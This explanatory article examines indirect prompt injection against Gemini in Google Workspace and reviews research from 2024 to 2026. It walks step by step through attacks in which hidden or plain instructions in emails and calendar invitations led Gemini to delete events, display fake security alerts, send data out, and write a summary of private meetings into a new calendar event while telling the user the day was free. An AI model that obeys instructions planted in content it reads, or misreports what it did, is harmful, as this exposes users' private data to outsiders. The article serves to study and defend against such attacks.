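# How Gemini in Google Workspace could leak mail and meeting data through new emails and calendar events

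## What Gemini can read and do in a Google Workspace account

Google Workspace is a set of online office programs that includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive for files, and the editors Docs, Sheets and Slides. Gemini is both Google's family of large language models and the assistants that run on them. In a Workspace account, Gemini can summarise a mail thread, look up a meeting or find a contract in Drive. In more and more places, it can also draft and send mail and add events to the calendar. Since 2024, security researchers have shown that this combination of reading and writing can leak private data. An outsider sends an email or calendar invitation containing instructions, Gemini reads them while helping the user with something else, and private data ends up where the outsider can read it.

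The reach of such an attack depends first on which Gemini product the user has. Google offers three relevant ones, and their abilities differ a good deal.

### The side panel, the Gemini app and Gemini Enterprise

The side panel is a chat window that opens beside a mailbox or document when the user clicks "Ask Gemini". According to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail (Workspace Labs)*, the Gmail panel can find information in earlier emails, Drive files and Calendar events. In November 2024, Google (2024) announced that the panel could also create calendar events, but at that time it could not add guests or create an event from an email. By September 2026, according to Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), users of Gmail, Docs, Slides, Drive and Chat could have Gemini write files, compose and send email, find open times and schedule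 meetings. Gemini shows a preview card and waits for the user to confirm before it sends or schedules anything. The Standard and Plus versions of the Business and Enterprise editions have all of these features, while Frontline Plus has only scheduling.

It is less certain whether Calendar has its own Gemini side panel. Android Central, in *Google Calendar's web client gains a Gemini in Workspace side panel*, reported a test version that could check the schedule, look up event details and create events. But in August 2026, Google listed only one Gemini feature under Calendar, "Help me schedule", which compares participants' availability and suggests times. This makes little difference to the risk of a leak, since the panel in Gmail can read the calendar anyway.

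Simpler Gemini features are available to more users than the panel is. On 10 November 2026, Google began to give every Workspace user aged 18 or over automatic summaries of long mail threads and "Help me write", which drafts text on request (Google, 2026). Both are on by default, though users and administrators can turn them off. Gemini therefore now reads incoming mail in many accounts where it cannot send any.

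The Gemini app is the chatbot at gemini.google.com and on phones. Google says that once a user connects it to Workspace, it can search and summarise Gmail, Docs and Drive, and create tasks, notes and calendar events. In a work or school account, the administrator has to allow the connection first. According to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, as of March 2026 the app could create, move, rename and cancel events, but it could not invite people or change the description or location of an existing event. It could write a free-text description for a new event. Google also warns there that changing an event can send email to its guests, which the "Undo" button cannot recall.

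By November 2026 the app could do more than that list, at least for some users. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* describes a version that phones two car dealerships, finds a free morning in the user's calendar and adds the appointment. Google was rolling it out in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Earlier that year, Google had announced Gemini Spark, an agent inside the app that runs around the clock and should ask before it sends email or adds events. It had also promised business customers a preview of Spark.

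Gemini Enterprise is a separate product from Google Cloud. A company links its assistant to mail, calendars and other data through "connectors", which give it the widest set of abilities that Google documents for any of the three. According to Google, the Gmail connector lets the assistant search and read threads, send, reply, forward, edit drafts, and create or delete filters (standing rules for incoming mail). The Calendar connector lets it search, create, update and delete events, answer invitations, and suggest times based on other people's free/busy data. Much of this is recent. Google dates the creation of calendar events to 12 December 2025 and the sending of mail to 23 March 2026. Ordinarily, according to Google's *Extend the assistant with actions*, the assistant prepares a draft event or email, and the user edits it and clicks "Send".

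### One question, step by step

Suppose a user types "Am I free on Tuesday?" A detailed public account of what happens next comes from three security researchers, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, who attacked the Gemini app and the Gemini version of Google Assistant and reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Their description fits the system of early 2025, when the main model was one such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro. That model talks to the user, plans the work, and passes tasks to specialised agents for Calendar, Gmail, Drive and so on, each with its own tools. The Tuesday question would run roughly like this:

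1. The question enters the model's context, meaning all the text the model has before it when it produces an answer. Google's standing instructions to the assistant are already there, along with anything said earlier in the chat.
2. The main model makes a plan. It needs the user's appointments, so it issues a tool call, a structured request to another program: list this user's events for Tuesday.
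3. The calendar tool looks them up and returns text, with times and titles and possibly places and descriptions.
4. The returned text joins the question in the context.
5. The model works through the whole context again and produces its next output. That may be the answer ("You are free after two"), or it may be another tool call, in which case the loop goes round once more.

Listing events only reads them, so nothing in the account has changed. If the user had asked Gemini to block out Tuesday afternoon, the loop would have ended with a write action, which is a tool call that creates or changes something outside the chat.

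The text a tool returns also stays in Gemini's context after the question is answered. If a user asks about Tuesday's events and then about Wednesday's in the same chat, everything the calendar tool returned for Tuesday is still in the context. Nassi and colleagues call the content of the current session short-term memory and distinguish it from long-term memory, which holds facts the user has saved and information from their files, mail and meetings.

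The current system still uses this loop. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, published in November 2026, describes a planner that takes in the output of tools and proposes actions, now with safety checks on both sides of it. In its example, the user makes one request about a surprise electricity bill, and Gemini goes through old statements in the mailbox, opens the utility's website, downloads PDFs and writes scripts to compare the figures. Such a request takes many rounds, compared with one for the Tuesday question, and nearly every round loads text that somebody other than the user wrote.

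### How data becomes a command

Calendar entries are also a mixture, since the user wrote some of the titles and descriptions that come back in step 3 and other people wrote the rest. An indirect prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider puts instructions into content that an AI assistant later reads and obeys. The outsider's text is an injected instruction once the assistant treats it as a command, and the ordinary request that makes Gemini load it ("Am I free on Tuesday?") is the trigger question. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, gives much the same definition on behalf of Google's security team and adds that the attack may sometimes work without any user input.

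In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim (Nassi and colleagues), whereas in a direct one the user is the attacker and tries to make the assistant misbehave. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection", naming it after SQL injection (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). In that older attack on websites, a visitor types database commands into a form, and the site runs them because it has pasted the visitor's words and its own commands into one string.

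A language model has the same weakness, and it is harder to fix. The model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. Google's instructions, the user's question and the description of Tuesday's lunch all arrive in that sequence. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data, but models have no equivalent. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), an unsigned summary of a conference talk by Google's Nicolas Lidzborski, contrasts this with computer memory, where a processor can mark a region as data and refuse to execute it. Nobody can mark tokens that way for a model. A developer can put labels around the retrieved text and train the model to follow them, but the labels are also tokens, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow them.

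Having the model ignore what emails say would not help either. One of Google's own sample requests for the Gemini app is to check the email that Alice sent about a weekend trip and add the trip to the calendar. To do that, Gemini has to take the new event's date, place and title from Alice's email. The email should supply these details but not determine which action Gemini takes. People make this distinction easily, but the model has to infer it each time from wording alone.

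Models also do not always produce the same output from the same input, as Willison points out, so an injected instruction that fails once may succeed later with no change to its text. The summary of Lidzborski's talk mentions attacks that work about one time in ten and that Google cannot fully eliminate. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an account is safe.

### Why access controls do not stop it

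The calendar returns its events in step 3 because the request uses the user's own permissions. For the side panels, Google presents this as a protection because Gemini can open only what the user can open. In Gemini Enterprise, the user explicitly grants permissions for each service. The Gmail permissions include searching, reading and sending messages.

This kind of access control checks whether an account has the right to do something. It stops an employee from using Gemini to fetch a payroll file he cannot open himself. It does not stop a request prompted by the text of an email, because the request comes from the right user's session, under a valid permission, for data that the user may see. Nothing in the request shows whether the user or the email prompted it. The permission is also broader than a single question may require. A user who lets the Enterprise assistant read Gmail to find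 one message gives it access to the whole mailbox.

The outsider, who cannot log in to the account, in effect uses Gemini's permissions. Lidzborski's talk calls this a "confused deputy" problem, an old computer security term for someone without authority steering a program that has it.

Gemini acts as the user, with one recent exception. In October 2026 Google Cloud announced a workplace agent, also named Gemini, that works towards a given goal across Gmail, Docs, Drive and outside programs such as Slack, as CBS News reported in *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). The agent can join a team as a standing member, with its own identity, email address and storage, and then does not act under any person's name, according to Infobae's *La IA Gemini de Google llega a Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Sheets* (2026). An injected instruction would then reach whatever the agent's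 account can open, including what the team shares with it. That may keep an individual's private mail out of reach, but the access check still cannot determine where a request came from. Few organisations are affected yet, because the agent is in private preview for enterprise customers, according to Sood's *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (2026).

### The three conditions for a leak

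According to Willison's June 2025 article, an attacker can use an injected instruction to steal data only if the assistant can do three things: access private data, take in text that an outsider controls, and communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The third requires an outbound channel, the route by which private data reaches someone who should not have it.

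Any Gemini feature that reads a mailbox meets the first two conditions, because the mailbox is private and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. Whether it also has an outbound channel depends on the product. An assistant that can send mail has one. A calendar event can be another if people outside the organisation can see it, and in January 2026 researchers disclosed a leak that ran through a newly created event. Willison also counts any web request, including one that only loads an image, and any link that the user clicks. A feature with no write actions, such as the thread summary, may therefore still be unsafe, depending on what the summary can display.

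The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of leak. The model must also follow the injected instruction, and the resulting tool call must get past any checks Google has in place. The conditions apply only to leaks. Nassi and colleagues made Gemini delete calendar events and switch on a boiler, and neither action needs an outbound channel.

Removing any one of the three would prevent the leak, but few people would use an email assistant that could not read private mail, or could read only what its owner had written. Vendors have mostly removed the third, the route by which data gets out. Willison counts more than a dozen AI products in which researchers have found such leaks since 2023, including Google's Bard, NotebookLM and AI Studio. He reports that in almost every case the vendor fixed the problem quickly, usually by closing that route.

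## How an outsider's text reaches Gemini

An outsider can directly bring about only one of the three conditions for a leak, by putting text where Gemini will read it. Nassi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the target's email address and can send a message or an invitation, but has no special training in attacking AI models. The text must then reach the mailbox or calendar, and the user usually has to ask something that makes Gemini load it.

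### The fields an outsider can fill

The sender of an email writes its subject and body, the organiser of a meeting writes the event's title and description, and someone who shares a file chooses its name and contents. Any of this text can enter Gemini's context as part of the data the user asked for.

Nassi and colleagues put their injected instructions in event titles and email subjects. These fields suit an attacker because almost any list of meetings or messages includes them, whereas a tool may leave out the description or the body. Descriptions and bodies hold more text, and strangers already fill them with unwanted content. Techlicious' *Google Calendar is adding scam billing notices to your schedule* describes a March 2026 campaign in which scammers sent fake renewal receipts as invitations, with a phone number in the event description. The scam targeted human readers and did not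 involve Gemini.

There is less evidence that injected instructions work in file names. Nassi, Cohen and Yair list Google Docs titles on their project website among the places where an injected instruction worked. The summary table in their paper also gives a Google Doc as the entry point for the abusive language, spam, phishing and disinformation scenarios. But the text describes using a meeting title in the abusive language and spam experiments, and it reports no separate experiment for phishing or disinformation.

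In June 2026, researchers reported that phone notifications could carry injected instructions, as mail, events and files can. A notification often repeats a message sender's words, so an assistant that reads notifications takes in text from anyone who can trigger one.

### Which invitations enter the calendar

An email reaches the inbox if it gets past the spam filter. Calendar has a separate setting, "Add invitations to my calendar", which determines what happens to an event that somebody else has created. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* gives three options:

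- "From everyone" adds every invitation sent directly to the user's address. If the invitation went to a Google Group, the user adds the event by replying to the email.
- "Only if the sender is known" adds an invitation automatically if the sender is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has interacted with the user before. Other invitations arrive by email only.
- "When I respond to the invitation in email" adds nothing until the user replies, even if the sender is a saved contact.

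Google introduced the strictest option in December 2021 and left it off by default (Google, 2021). It added the middle option in July 2022 and presented it as a measure against spam in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022).

The default is most likely still "From everyone", though Google doesn't name a default on its help page for users or on the equivalent page for administrators, *Automatically add events to calendars*. Techlicious reports that Calendar adds invitations from strangers unless the user has changed the setting. Berkeley Lab, warning its staff about calendar phishing, also describes automatic adding as Google's default. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que un desconocido te llene el calendario del celular* (2026) repeated the claim in November, but it draws partly on Techlicious, so it adds little independent support. *New admin controls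 for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, thenote.app's second-hand summary of an August 2026 Google announcement, also gives "From everyone" as the default.

Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* describes a different default, in which an invitation from a new contact is not added until the recipient clicks "I know the sender" and accepts. Both accounts may be accurate for different users, because an organisation can set its own default for everyone who hasn't chosen a setting personally. Exame's *Convites desconhecidos no Google Agenda* (2026) reports that Brown University and Mount Holyoke College have switched their students and staff to the "known senders" option. Since August 2026, administrators can also restrict which of the three options their users may choose.

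The middle option stops the simplest case, a stranger who sends an invitation to an address found online. It does not stop a colleague, a former partner or anyone else the user has dealt with, and Nassi and colleagues point out that such people may have the strongest motives to spy on someone. A saved contact whose account has been hacked also still counts as known, as Exame notes, and one mistaken click on "I know the sender" lets in later invitations from that address. Google warns that senders may be able to tell that they are not in the user's contacts, and Nassi and colleagues expect this to put some people off choosing the option.

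Both restrictive settings leave the mail route open, because the invitation still arrives as an email containing text the organiser wrote. If the event is kept off the calendar, Gemini will probably not load that text to answer a question about Tuesday's meetings, but it still might when answering one about recent mail.

Under "From everyone", the reverse can happen, and the calendar can show an event whose email was filtered out. Infobae reports this for emails sent to spam. ConsumerAffairs' *Fake Google Calendar entries give phishing scams a new way* cites the security firm Sublime Security for a similar gap, in which an event may stay visible after a company's security system has intercepted the message. Sublime also counted 1,216% more calendar-based attacks in August 2026 than in July, though only among attacks it observed itself. These were again scams aimed at people, like the fake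 renewal notices Google investigated for *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*. They show that criminals use this delivery route at scale, but they are not evidence that anyone is using it against Gemini.

Changing the setting affects only new invitations, so an event already on the calendar stays until the user deletes it. In August, Google (2026) added a way to block a person in Calendar, which removes the current event and stops further invitations from that person. The user has to notice the first invitation before they can block the sender.

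### Waiting for a trigger question

An instruction injected into a calendar event has no effect until a tool call brings it into Gemini's context, which may be weeks after the outsider sent it. The outsider can influence the timing by choosing the event's date, since an event on Tuesday is likely to be returned when the user asks about Tuesday. An instruction in an email usually enters the context when the user asks Gemini to read or summarise recent messages.

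Security researchers often classify attacks by how many clicks they need from the victim. Nassi and colleagues call theirs a "1/2-click" attack. The user has to ask Gemini something, but it is a harmless-looking question that many people ask several times a day. The usual advice about suspicious links and attachments doesn't help because the user opens neither.

Some Gemini features run without the user asking a question. In 2024, the Gemini panel in Slides summarised a presentation as soon as the user opened it. Gmail also summarises long mail threads automatically.

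An injected instruction can also stay inactive in the context after Gemini has read it. In several of the 2025 experiments, Gemini acted on the instruction only when the user sent another message, such as a thank-you for the answer. This delay got the attack past a restriction on which parts of the assistant could start others. It can also make the unwanted action harder for the user to trace, because the question about meetings gets a normal-looking answer and the action comes only after the next message, which didn't ask for anything.

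The user may never see the injected instruction. People often ask Gemini for the week's meetings so that they don't have to look through the calendar themselves. The sender can also make the text invisible to the user, for example by setting it in white on a white background, and the model will still receive it. The instruction can be in a part of a document that few people open, such as the speaker notes of a presentation. It may also be in a different document from the one the user asked about, as the first public tests on Workspace showed.

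### The first demonstrations, in 2024 and 2025

Jason Martin and Kenneth Yeung of the security company HiddenLayer ran those tests by planting instructions in Gmail, Slides and Drive. They published the results in September 2024 in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*.

The researchers first sent themselves an email containing injected instructions. When they asked the Gmail side panel about it, Gemini addressed the user by a silly name and recited a poem. A second email had instructions in white text, meant to take effect when the user asked about a trip to Cancún. Gemini answered with a false warning that the user's password had been compromised and gave a web address, imitating Google's, for changing it. Both emails also told Gemini not to reveal what they contained. The output went only to the user, and no private data left the account. However,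 an attacker could have stolen a password if the user had believed the warning and typed it into the attacker's site.

In Slides, Martin and Yeung put the instructions in the speaker notes, and Gemini wrote a poem based on the lyrics of a pop song instead of summarizing the presentation.

The Drive test shows most clearly how injected text reaches Gemini. The researchers stored two documents, a rant about bananas and a file with injected instructions under an unrelated name. When they asked for a summary of the banana document, Gemini followed the instructions in the other file. Gemini in Drive answers a question by searching the files it can access and loading those that seem relevant, so files the user didn't ask about can also enter the context.

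They then shared the planted file from a second account, but their first attempt failed. Gemini correctly replied that the receiving account held no document about bananas, but it offered to summarise the shared file, which showed that it could find the file. The attack worked after they gave a shared document a name that mentioned bananas and asked for a summary. A file name that contains no instructions can therefore still help an attacker, because it influences whether Gemini retrieves the file.

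The researchers ran these demonstrations on their own accounts. The results show that the attacks were possible but give little indication of how often they would succeed. Google marked the reports "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and did not track them as a security issue. That decision was hard to defend for the fake password warning, because the user could not tell which parts of an answer came from Google's assistant and which came from a stranger. It did have some logic in September 2024, when Gemini's panel mostly produced text for the user to read and could not yet create calendar events.

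In July 2025 Marco Figueroa reported an attack closely resembling the Gmail attack for 0din, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for flaws in AI systems. The email again contained instructions hidden from the recipient. This time the user clicked Gmail's button for summarising a message, and Gemini added a false security alert to the summary, with a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, which mail filters look for first. Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the technique in real attacks and was still adding defences.

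Google's attitude had changed by then. It had accepted a much larger report in February 2025 through its reward programme for security flaws, and it asked those researchers for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes.

### The experiments in "Invitation Is All You Need"

Nassi, Cohen and Yair sent that report to Google on 22 February 2025, with videos of the attacks. They tested three assistants: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They attacked only their own accounts and devices. They assumed the target was a private individual with Gmail, Google Calendar and perhaps some connected home appliances, so the results may not apply to the Workspace side panel or to Gemini Enterprise. They also note that the safeguards Google has since described were either ineffective or not yet in place during the study.

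The authors list 14 attack scenarios, ranging from spam and abusive language to opening a window in the user's flat and starting a Zoom video stream. Two of them sent meeting titles and an email subject to an outside server. The authors state that they demonstrated and filmed all 14, but the text supports only 11 as separate experiments. Of the other three, they infer phishing from the spam experiment, in which Gemini showed the user a link chosen by the attacker. For disinformation, they rely on earlier work by another researcher. They extrapolate from the email theft to the last scenario, a worm that steals contacts from one mailbox and mails itself to them.

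One of the 11 changed the calendar itself. The researchers sent an invitation with an injected instruction in its title, and the user asked Gemini to read out the week's events. Gemini loaded the title along with the real meetings, then called the tool for deleting events, which removed a randomly chosen event from the calendar. The researchers report that they added events "in the same way" but give no further detail.

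The user had asked only to hear the schedule, but the injected instruction led Gemini to perform a write action. The experiment needed only the Calendar tools, because the same part of Gemini that read the malicious title could also delete events. An attacker in that position doesn't need to reach another service.

### How the study scores the risk

To compare the scenarios, Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that carmakers use for computer security. They rate each scenario's impact on a five-step scale from negligible to critical, and its likelihood as the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores meaning an easier attack. They then estimate the likelihood again, assuming Gemini has the defences they propose, which include isolating its agents from each other, checking the agents' inputs and outputs, and asking the user to confirm some actions.

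| Factor | As tested | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of AI processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing degree) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (how the safeguards work inside) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (an everyday question) | 2 (an everyday question) |
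| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, "very likely" | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17, "unlikely" |

The first column is based on attacks that the authors carried out. The second is their judgement of what an attacker would need, which no experiment tested. A small change in that judgement would also change the result. The band for "unlikely" ends at 1.2, so one extra point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and the label to "moderately likely". For example, if the attack took weeks to prepare instead of months, email theft, video streaming and the other scenarios with severe or critical impact would go back to "high" risk under the authors' table.

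The first result is less sensitive to small changes in scoring. Removing one point would lower 2.5 to 2.33 and the label to "likely", but every scenario the authors rate high or worse would stay at least "high".

However, "very likely" here describes only how easy the attack is to attempt. None of the six factors in the score is the attack success rate, so the score doesn't account for how often Gemini follows the injected instruction. It also leaves out the invitation setting, which the paper discusses elsewhere.

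The paper's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Its list of scenarios gives 10 of 14, or 71%, with four rated critical, two very high and four high. Two other counts give 73%. The summary table lists video streaming twice, once through an invitation and once through an email, and counting these entries separately gives 11 of 15. Leaving out the three scenarios without an experiment of their own gives 8 of 11. The paper doesn't explain which count it uses, but the difference is small, and the share hardly depends on the undemonstrated scenarios.

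Deleting or adding events is among the scenarios below that line. The paper rates it a medium risk, because a user can easily reschedule a deleted meeting, and considers its effect on privacy negligible. This assessment seems fair for deleting events but now looks too low for adding them, since the leak disclosed in January 2026 used a new calendar event to carry private data out.

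## The January 2026 leak through a new calendar event

Gemini can leak private information by writing it into a new calendar event that other people can open. Miggo Security, an application security company, describes a leak of this kind in *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, which it published on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

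The attack was new in how it got data out. Gemini could write the stolen data into the same calendar it had read, so it didn't have to send mail or contact an outside server. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites to steal* instead presented the calendar as a new way to deliver injected instructions, which it said had previously come only by email. Nassi and colleagues had already used invitations for this in early 2025, including one that made Gemini delete an event. Discussing a different weakness, the security firm Praetorian said that any field, log or file an assistant can write to may become a channel for sending data out. The Hacker News quoted those remarks in its report on the Miggo attack.

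### From the invitation to the new event

Miggo Security divides the attack into a payload, a trigger and a leak. In terms of what went in, what Gemini did and what came out, it ran as follows:

1. The attacker created a calendar event and invited the target. The event's description contained a request in everyday language, worded like a chore that a user might give an assistant. It asked for a summary of all the user's meetings on one particular day, a new event with that summary in its description, and a short reassuring answer.
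2. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about the schedule, such as whether Saturday was free. To answer it, Gemini loaded the relevant events, and the attacker's event was among them.
3. Gemini summarised the day's meetings, including the private ones, and created a new event with an inconspicuous title. The summary went into the description.
4. Gemini told the user that the time slot was free.
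5. Anyone with permission to see the new event's details could now read the summary.

The attack worked because Gemini loaded event descriptions along with titles, times and attendees. The researchers don't mention any disguise such as white text, so a user who opened the event could presumably have read the request. It would have looked odd in an invitation, but nothing in it was suspicious in itself, so it also got past a separate model that Google had deployed to detect malicious prompts. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) prints a sample instruction and suggests that an attacker might bury or obscure the text, but neither detail comes from the researchers.

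Step 3 combines reading with a write action. Miggo Security names only the tool call that creates the event, so it is unclear whether Gemini needed a second request to fetch the day's meetings or already had them in its context from the user's question. Miggo also doesn't say whether Gemini asked the user to confirm. If Gemini had shown the new event and waited for approval, as Google now says the side panel does, the user could have noticed the summary.

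The attacker wrote the prepared answer without knowing what the user had planned, so it was false on any day with meetings, a weakness that the coverage overlooked. A user who remembered having an appointment on Saturday might have checked the calendar and found the new event with the whole summary in it.

### Which Gemini product, and when

Miggo Security describes its target, "Gemini", as an assistant for Google Calendar but does not specify the product or model version. It also gives no dates for the test, its report to Google or the fix.

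The injected instruction specified the meetings on Saturday 19 July, a date that fell on a Saturday in 2025 but falls on a Sunday in 2026. The test therefore probably took place in or shortly before July 2025, about six months before publication. If so, the attack still worked after the 90-day period that Google had requested from Nassi and colleagues in February 2025 while preparing fixes for their attacks.

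A July test would also suggest that the researchers used the side panel or the Gemini app, which could both already create events. Google says Gemini Enterprise gained that ability in December 2025. This inference rests on a single date, and the researchers could easily confirm or correct it.

### Who can read a calendar event

Gemini created the new event in the user's account, so the event belonged to the user. The attacker had sent the original invitation, but that gave them no right to see the new event, because organising a meeting does not let someone browse the rest of a guest's calendar.

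According to Google, a calendar's owner can give other people access to an event either by sharing the whole calendar at a chosen level or by inviting them to that event. On a shared calendar, what people see also depends on whether the event's visibility is set to default, public or private. Default follows the calendar's sharing level, while public can show more than that level allows and private can show less.

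Google's *Change the visibility of events or tasks on your calendar* explains how level and visibility combine, and Google's *Choose what others can do with your calendar* adds a newer level for people who may edit the calendar but not see its private events. Together they give this picture:

| Sharing level | Default event | Public event | Private event |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only free/busy | "Busy" | All details | "Busy" |
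| See event details | All details | All details | "Busy" |
| Make changes, with private events as free/busy | All details | All details | "Busy", or nothing if the owner is free at that time |
| Make changes and see event details | All details | All details | All details |
| Make changes and manage sharing | All details | All details | All details |

The event details include the description, where Gemini put the summary. The calendar's owner can choose one level of access for the whole organisation and others for particular people. If two levels cover the same person, the broader one applies.

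Many employees never choose how much of their calendar to share with colleagues, so their administrator's default applies. Google offers administrators three options: no sharing, only free/busy information, or all information. Under the third option, every colleague can read the description of a new event unless its owner marks the event as private. Google doesn't say in its instructions to administrators which option a new organisation starts with.

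Administrators set a separate limit on sharing outside the organisation, which users cannot exceed. If they allow only free/busy information, an outsider sees "Busy" even when the user wants to share more. Administrators with permission to manage calendars can see every event's details however the owner shares the calendar, so they would learn nothing new from this leak.

Miggo Security states that the new event was visible to the attacker in "many enterprise calendar configurations", but doesn't say which configurations or how many organisations use them. The claim is plausible for an attacker inside the organisation, since one of Google's three standard defaults shows event details to all colleagues. But Glow Connect's *Contacts and Calendar* describes a Workspace service for schools in which primary calendars show only free/busy information to colleagues and outsiders. If an event were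 created there on a teacher's primary calendar, everyone else would see only a block of busy time.

News reports described this condition differently. SiliconANGLE changed "many" to "some", and TechRepublic wrote in *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* (2026) that the event "may be visible" in some workplaces. SecurityWeek dropped the condition in *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* and reported that the attacker could open the new event. Its readers would conclude that a stranger could use the attack on any Gemini user.

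### Whether Gemini invited the attacker

TechRadar explains the last step differently. In its version, Gemini creates the event and then adds the attacker to it, which would give the attacker direct access. If this were correct, the user's sharing settings would hardly matter.

TechRadar's mention of an added guest is very probably a mistake. TechRadar credits The Hacker News, whose report mentions no added guest and repeats Miggo Security's statement about calendar configurations. Miggo lists three things that the instruction told Gemini to do, and inviting somebody is not one of them. Miggo published only parts of the instruction, so the full text may have included a fourth. But the statement about configurations would make little sense if the attacker had been a guest, because a guest can read an event under any configuration.

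Google's product descriptions also suggest that Gemini did not add a guest to the event. The side panel could not add guests in November 2024, and the Gemini app could not in March 2026. The panel may have gained the ability by mid-2025, so this evidence is weaker for the panel than for the app.

Malwarebytes suggests a third possibility, that anyone with the invite link could read the new event. Calendar's invite links do show an event's details to anyone who opens them, even if the event is private. However, the organiser, in this case the victim, has to create and share the link, and Miggo describes no step in which the victim or Gemini creates one. Google also offers these links only in personal accounts, not work accounts.

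Most likely, therefore, the attacker was not a guest and could see the event only if the user's calendar settings already let the attacker see event details.

### Three meetings and three readers

In a hypothetical example, Maria works for a company that shares calendars internally as free/busy only and allows no more than that for outsiders. She has three meetings on Tuesday. The first two, about a website redesign and a budget, have default visibility. She has marked the third, an appointment with an employment lawyer, as private.

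Three people would like to know what she is doing:

- Ben is on her team, and Maria has given him the level "See event details".
- Carla works in another department and sees only free/busy information.
- Dmitri works elsewhere. Maria's calendar is not public and she hasn't shared it with him.

One of them sends Maria an invitation with an injected instruction in the description, and it appears on her calendar. When she asks Gemini whether she is free on Tuesday, Gemini creates a new event with default visibility and no guests, and writes a summary of all three meetings in its description.

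| Reader | Before the attack | After Gemini creates the event | If the reader is also a guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Details of the website and budget meetings, "Busy" for the third | Also learns about the lawyer | Learns nothing further |
| Carla | Three "Busy" blocks | At most one more "Busy" block | Learns about all three meetings |
| Dmitri | Nothing | Nothing | Learns about all three meetings |

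Only Ben learns anything from the new event, and he learns about just one meeting, because he could already read about the redesign and the budget. Anyone with enough access to read the new event can already read the user's ordinary meetings, so the leak adds little besides the private ones. It could also reveal a guest list that an organiser had hidden, if Gemini included the names in its summary.

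That one meeting may still be the most sensitive entry on the calendar. Maria marked it as private because people like Ben can see the rest. An appointment with a lawyer, a doctor or another employer can harm her more if a colleague learns of it than if a stranger does.

More access does not always mean a larger leak. If Ben were Maria's assistant and had full access to her calendar, including editing and private events, he would have known about the lawyer before the attack. With the newer editing level, which hides private events, his result would be the same as in the table. If the company's default were "Share all information", Carla and every other colleague with the same access would be in Ben's position, and the private appointment would be exposed to the whole company.

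Dmitri, the stranger whom most readers of the news reports will have imagined, learns nothing in this example. He would have to get into the account of someone like Ben, or Maria's calendar would have to be public. Google's documentation is inconsistent about what a public calendar would show him. Google warns users that people can find all details of events on a public calendar, even if the owner changes an event's visibility. For administrators, Google describes an external sharing level that shows everything except private events. If the description for administrators is correct, Dmitri would learn about the lawyer from the new event, but if the warning to users is correct, he could have read about the lawyer without any attack.

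Carla and Dmitri could see the new event if they were added as guests. Calendar accepts any email address as a guest, even if the person doesn't use Google Calendar, according to Google's *Invite people to your Calendar event*. A guest normally receives the invitation by email and a copy of the event on their own calendar. Marking the event as private would hide it from Ben if he wasn't a guest, but guests could still see it, because Google's *Enum Visibility* defines private events as visible to attendees.

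The summary can also spread through the guest's copy of the event. Google explains that the guest's sharing settings determine who else can see that copy, so if Carla's calendar were public, anyone could read an event with default visibility there. Guests can also invite more people unless the organiser turns this off, according to Google's *Events*, a technical reference for developers. Maria could delete the event once she noticed it, but she could not recall an invitation already in Dmitri's mailbox. Adding the attacker as a guest would leave the attacker's address in the event's guest list on Maria's calendar, whereas Ben can read the summary without appearing in the event.

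Deleting the event quickly may not keep it from Ben either. People who can see a calendar's event details can subscribe to email alerts about new events, so he could learn of this one soon after Gemini created it.

### The claim of "no user interaction"

Miggo Security writes that the attack gave access to private meeting data "without any direct user interaction". SecurityWeek repeated this claim without the word "direct". TechRadar wrote that the attack needed minimal interaction, which is more accurate.

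The user did not have to open the invitation, accept it or click a link. But step 2 requires the user to ask Gemini a question, so someone who never asks about their schedule would not have set off the attack as the researchers describe it. The event also has to be on the calendar, and whether a stranger's invitation appears there depends on the user's invitation setting.

"Direct" may mean that the user never dealt with the malicious event itself. In that case, the attack belongs in the same class as those of Nassi and colleagues, who counted an everyday question as half a click. Miggo Security also states that the attacker could read the data without the target "ever taking any action", but this is true only after the target has asked the question.

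The difference matters little for people who ask Gemini about their day every morning. It matters more for an organisation trying to count the staff who were exposed, because that number depends on who uses Gemini with the calendar, not only on who has an account.

### The claim of bypassed privacy controls

Miggo Security also calls the result a bypass of Calendar's privacy controls and an "authorization bypass". Whether this is right depends on which control is meant, so the permission behind each step matters.

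Gemini used the user's permissions to read the private events and create the new one. The attacker then opened the new event, whose details were visible to them under the calendar's sharing level. Calendar's rules permitted each of these actions, and the researchers don't report any fault in the rules. Ben never gets access to the appointment with the lawyer, which still appears to him as "Busy".

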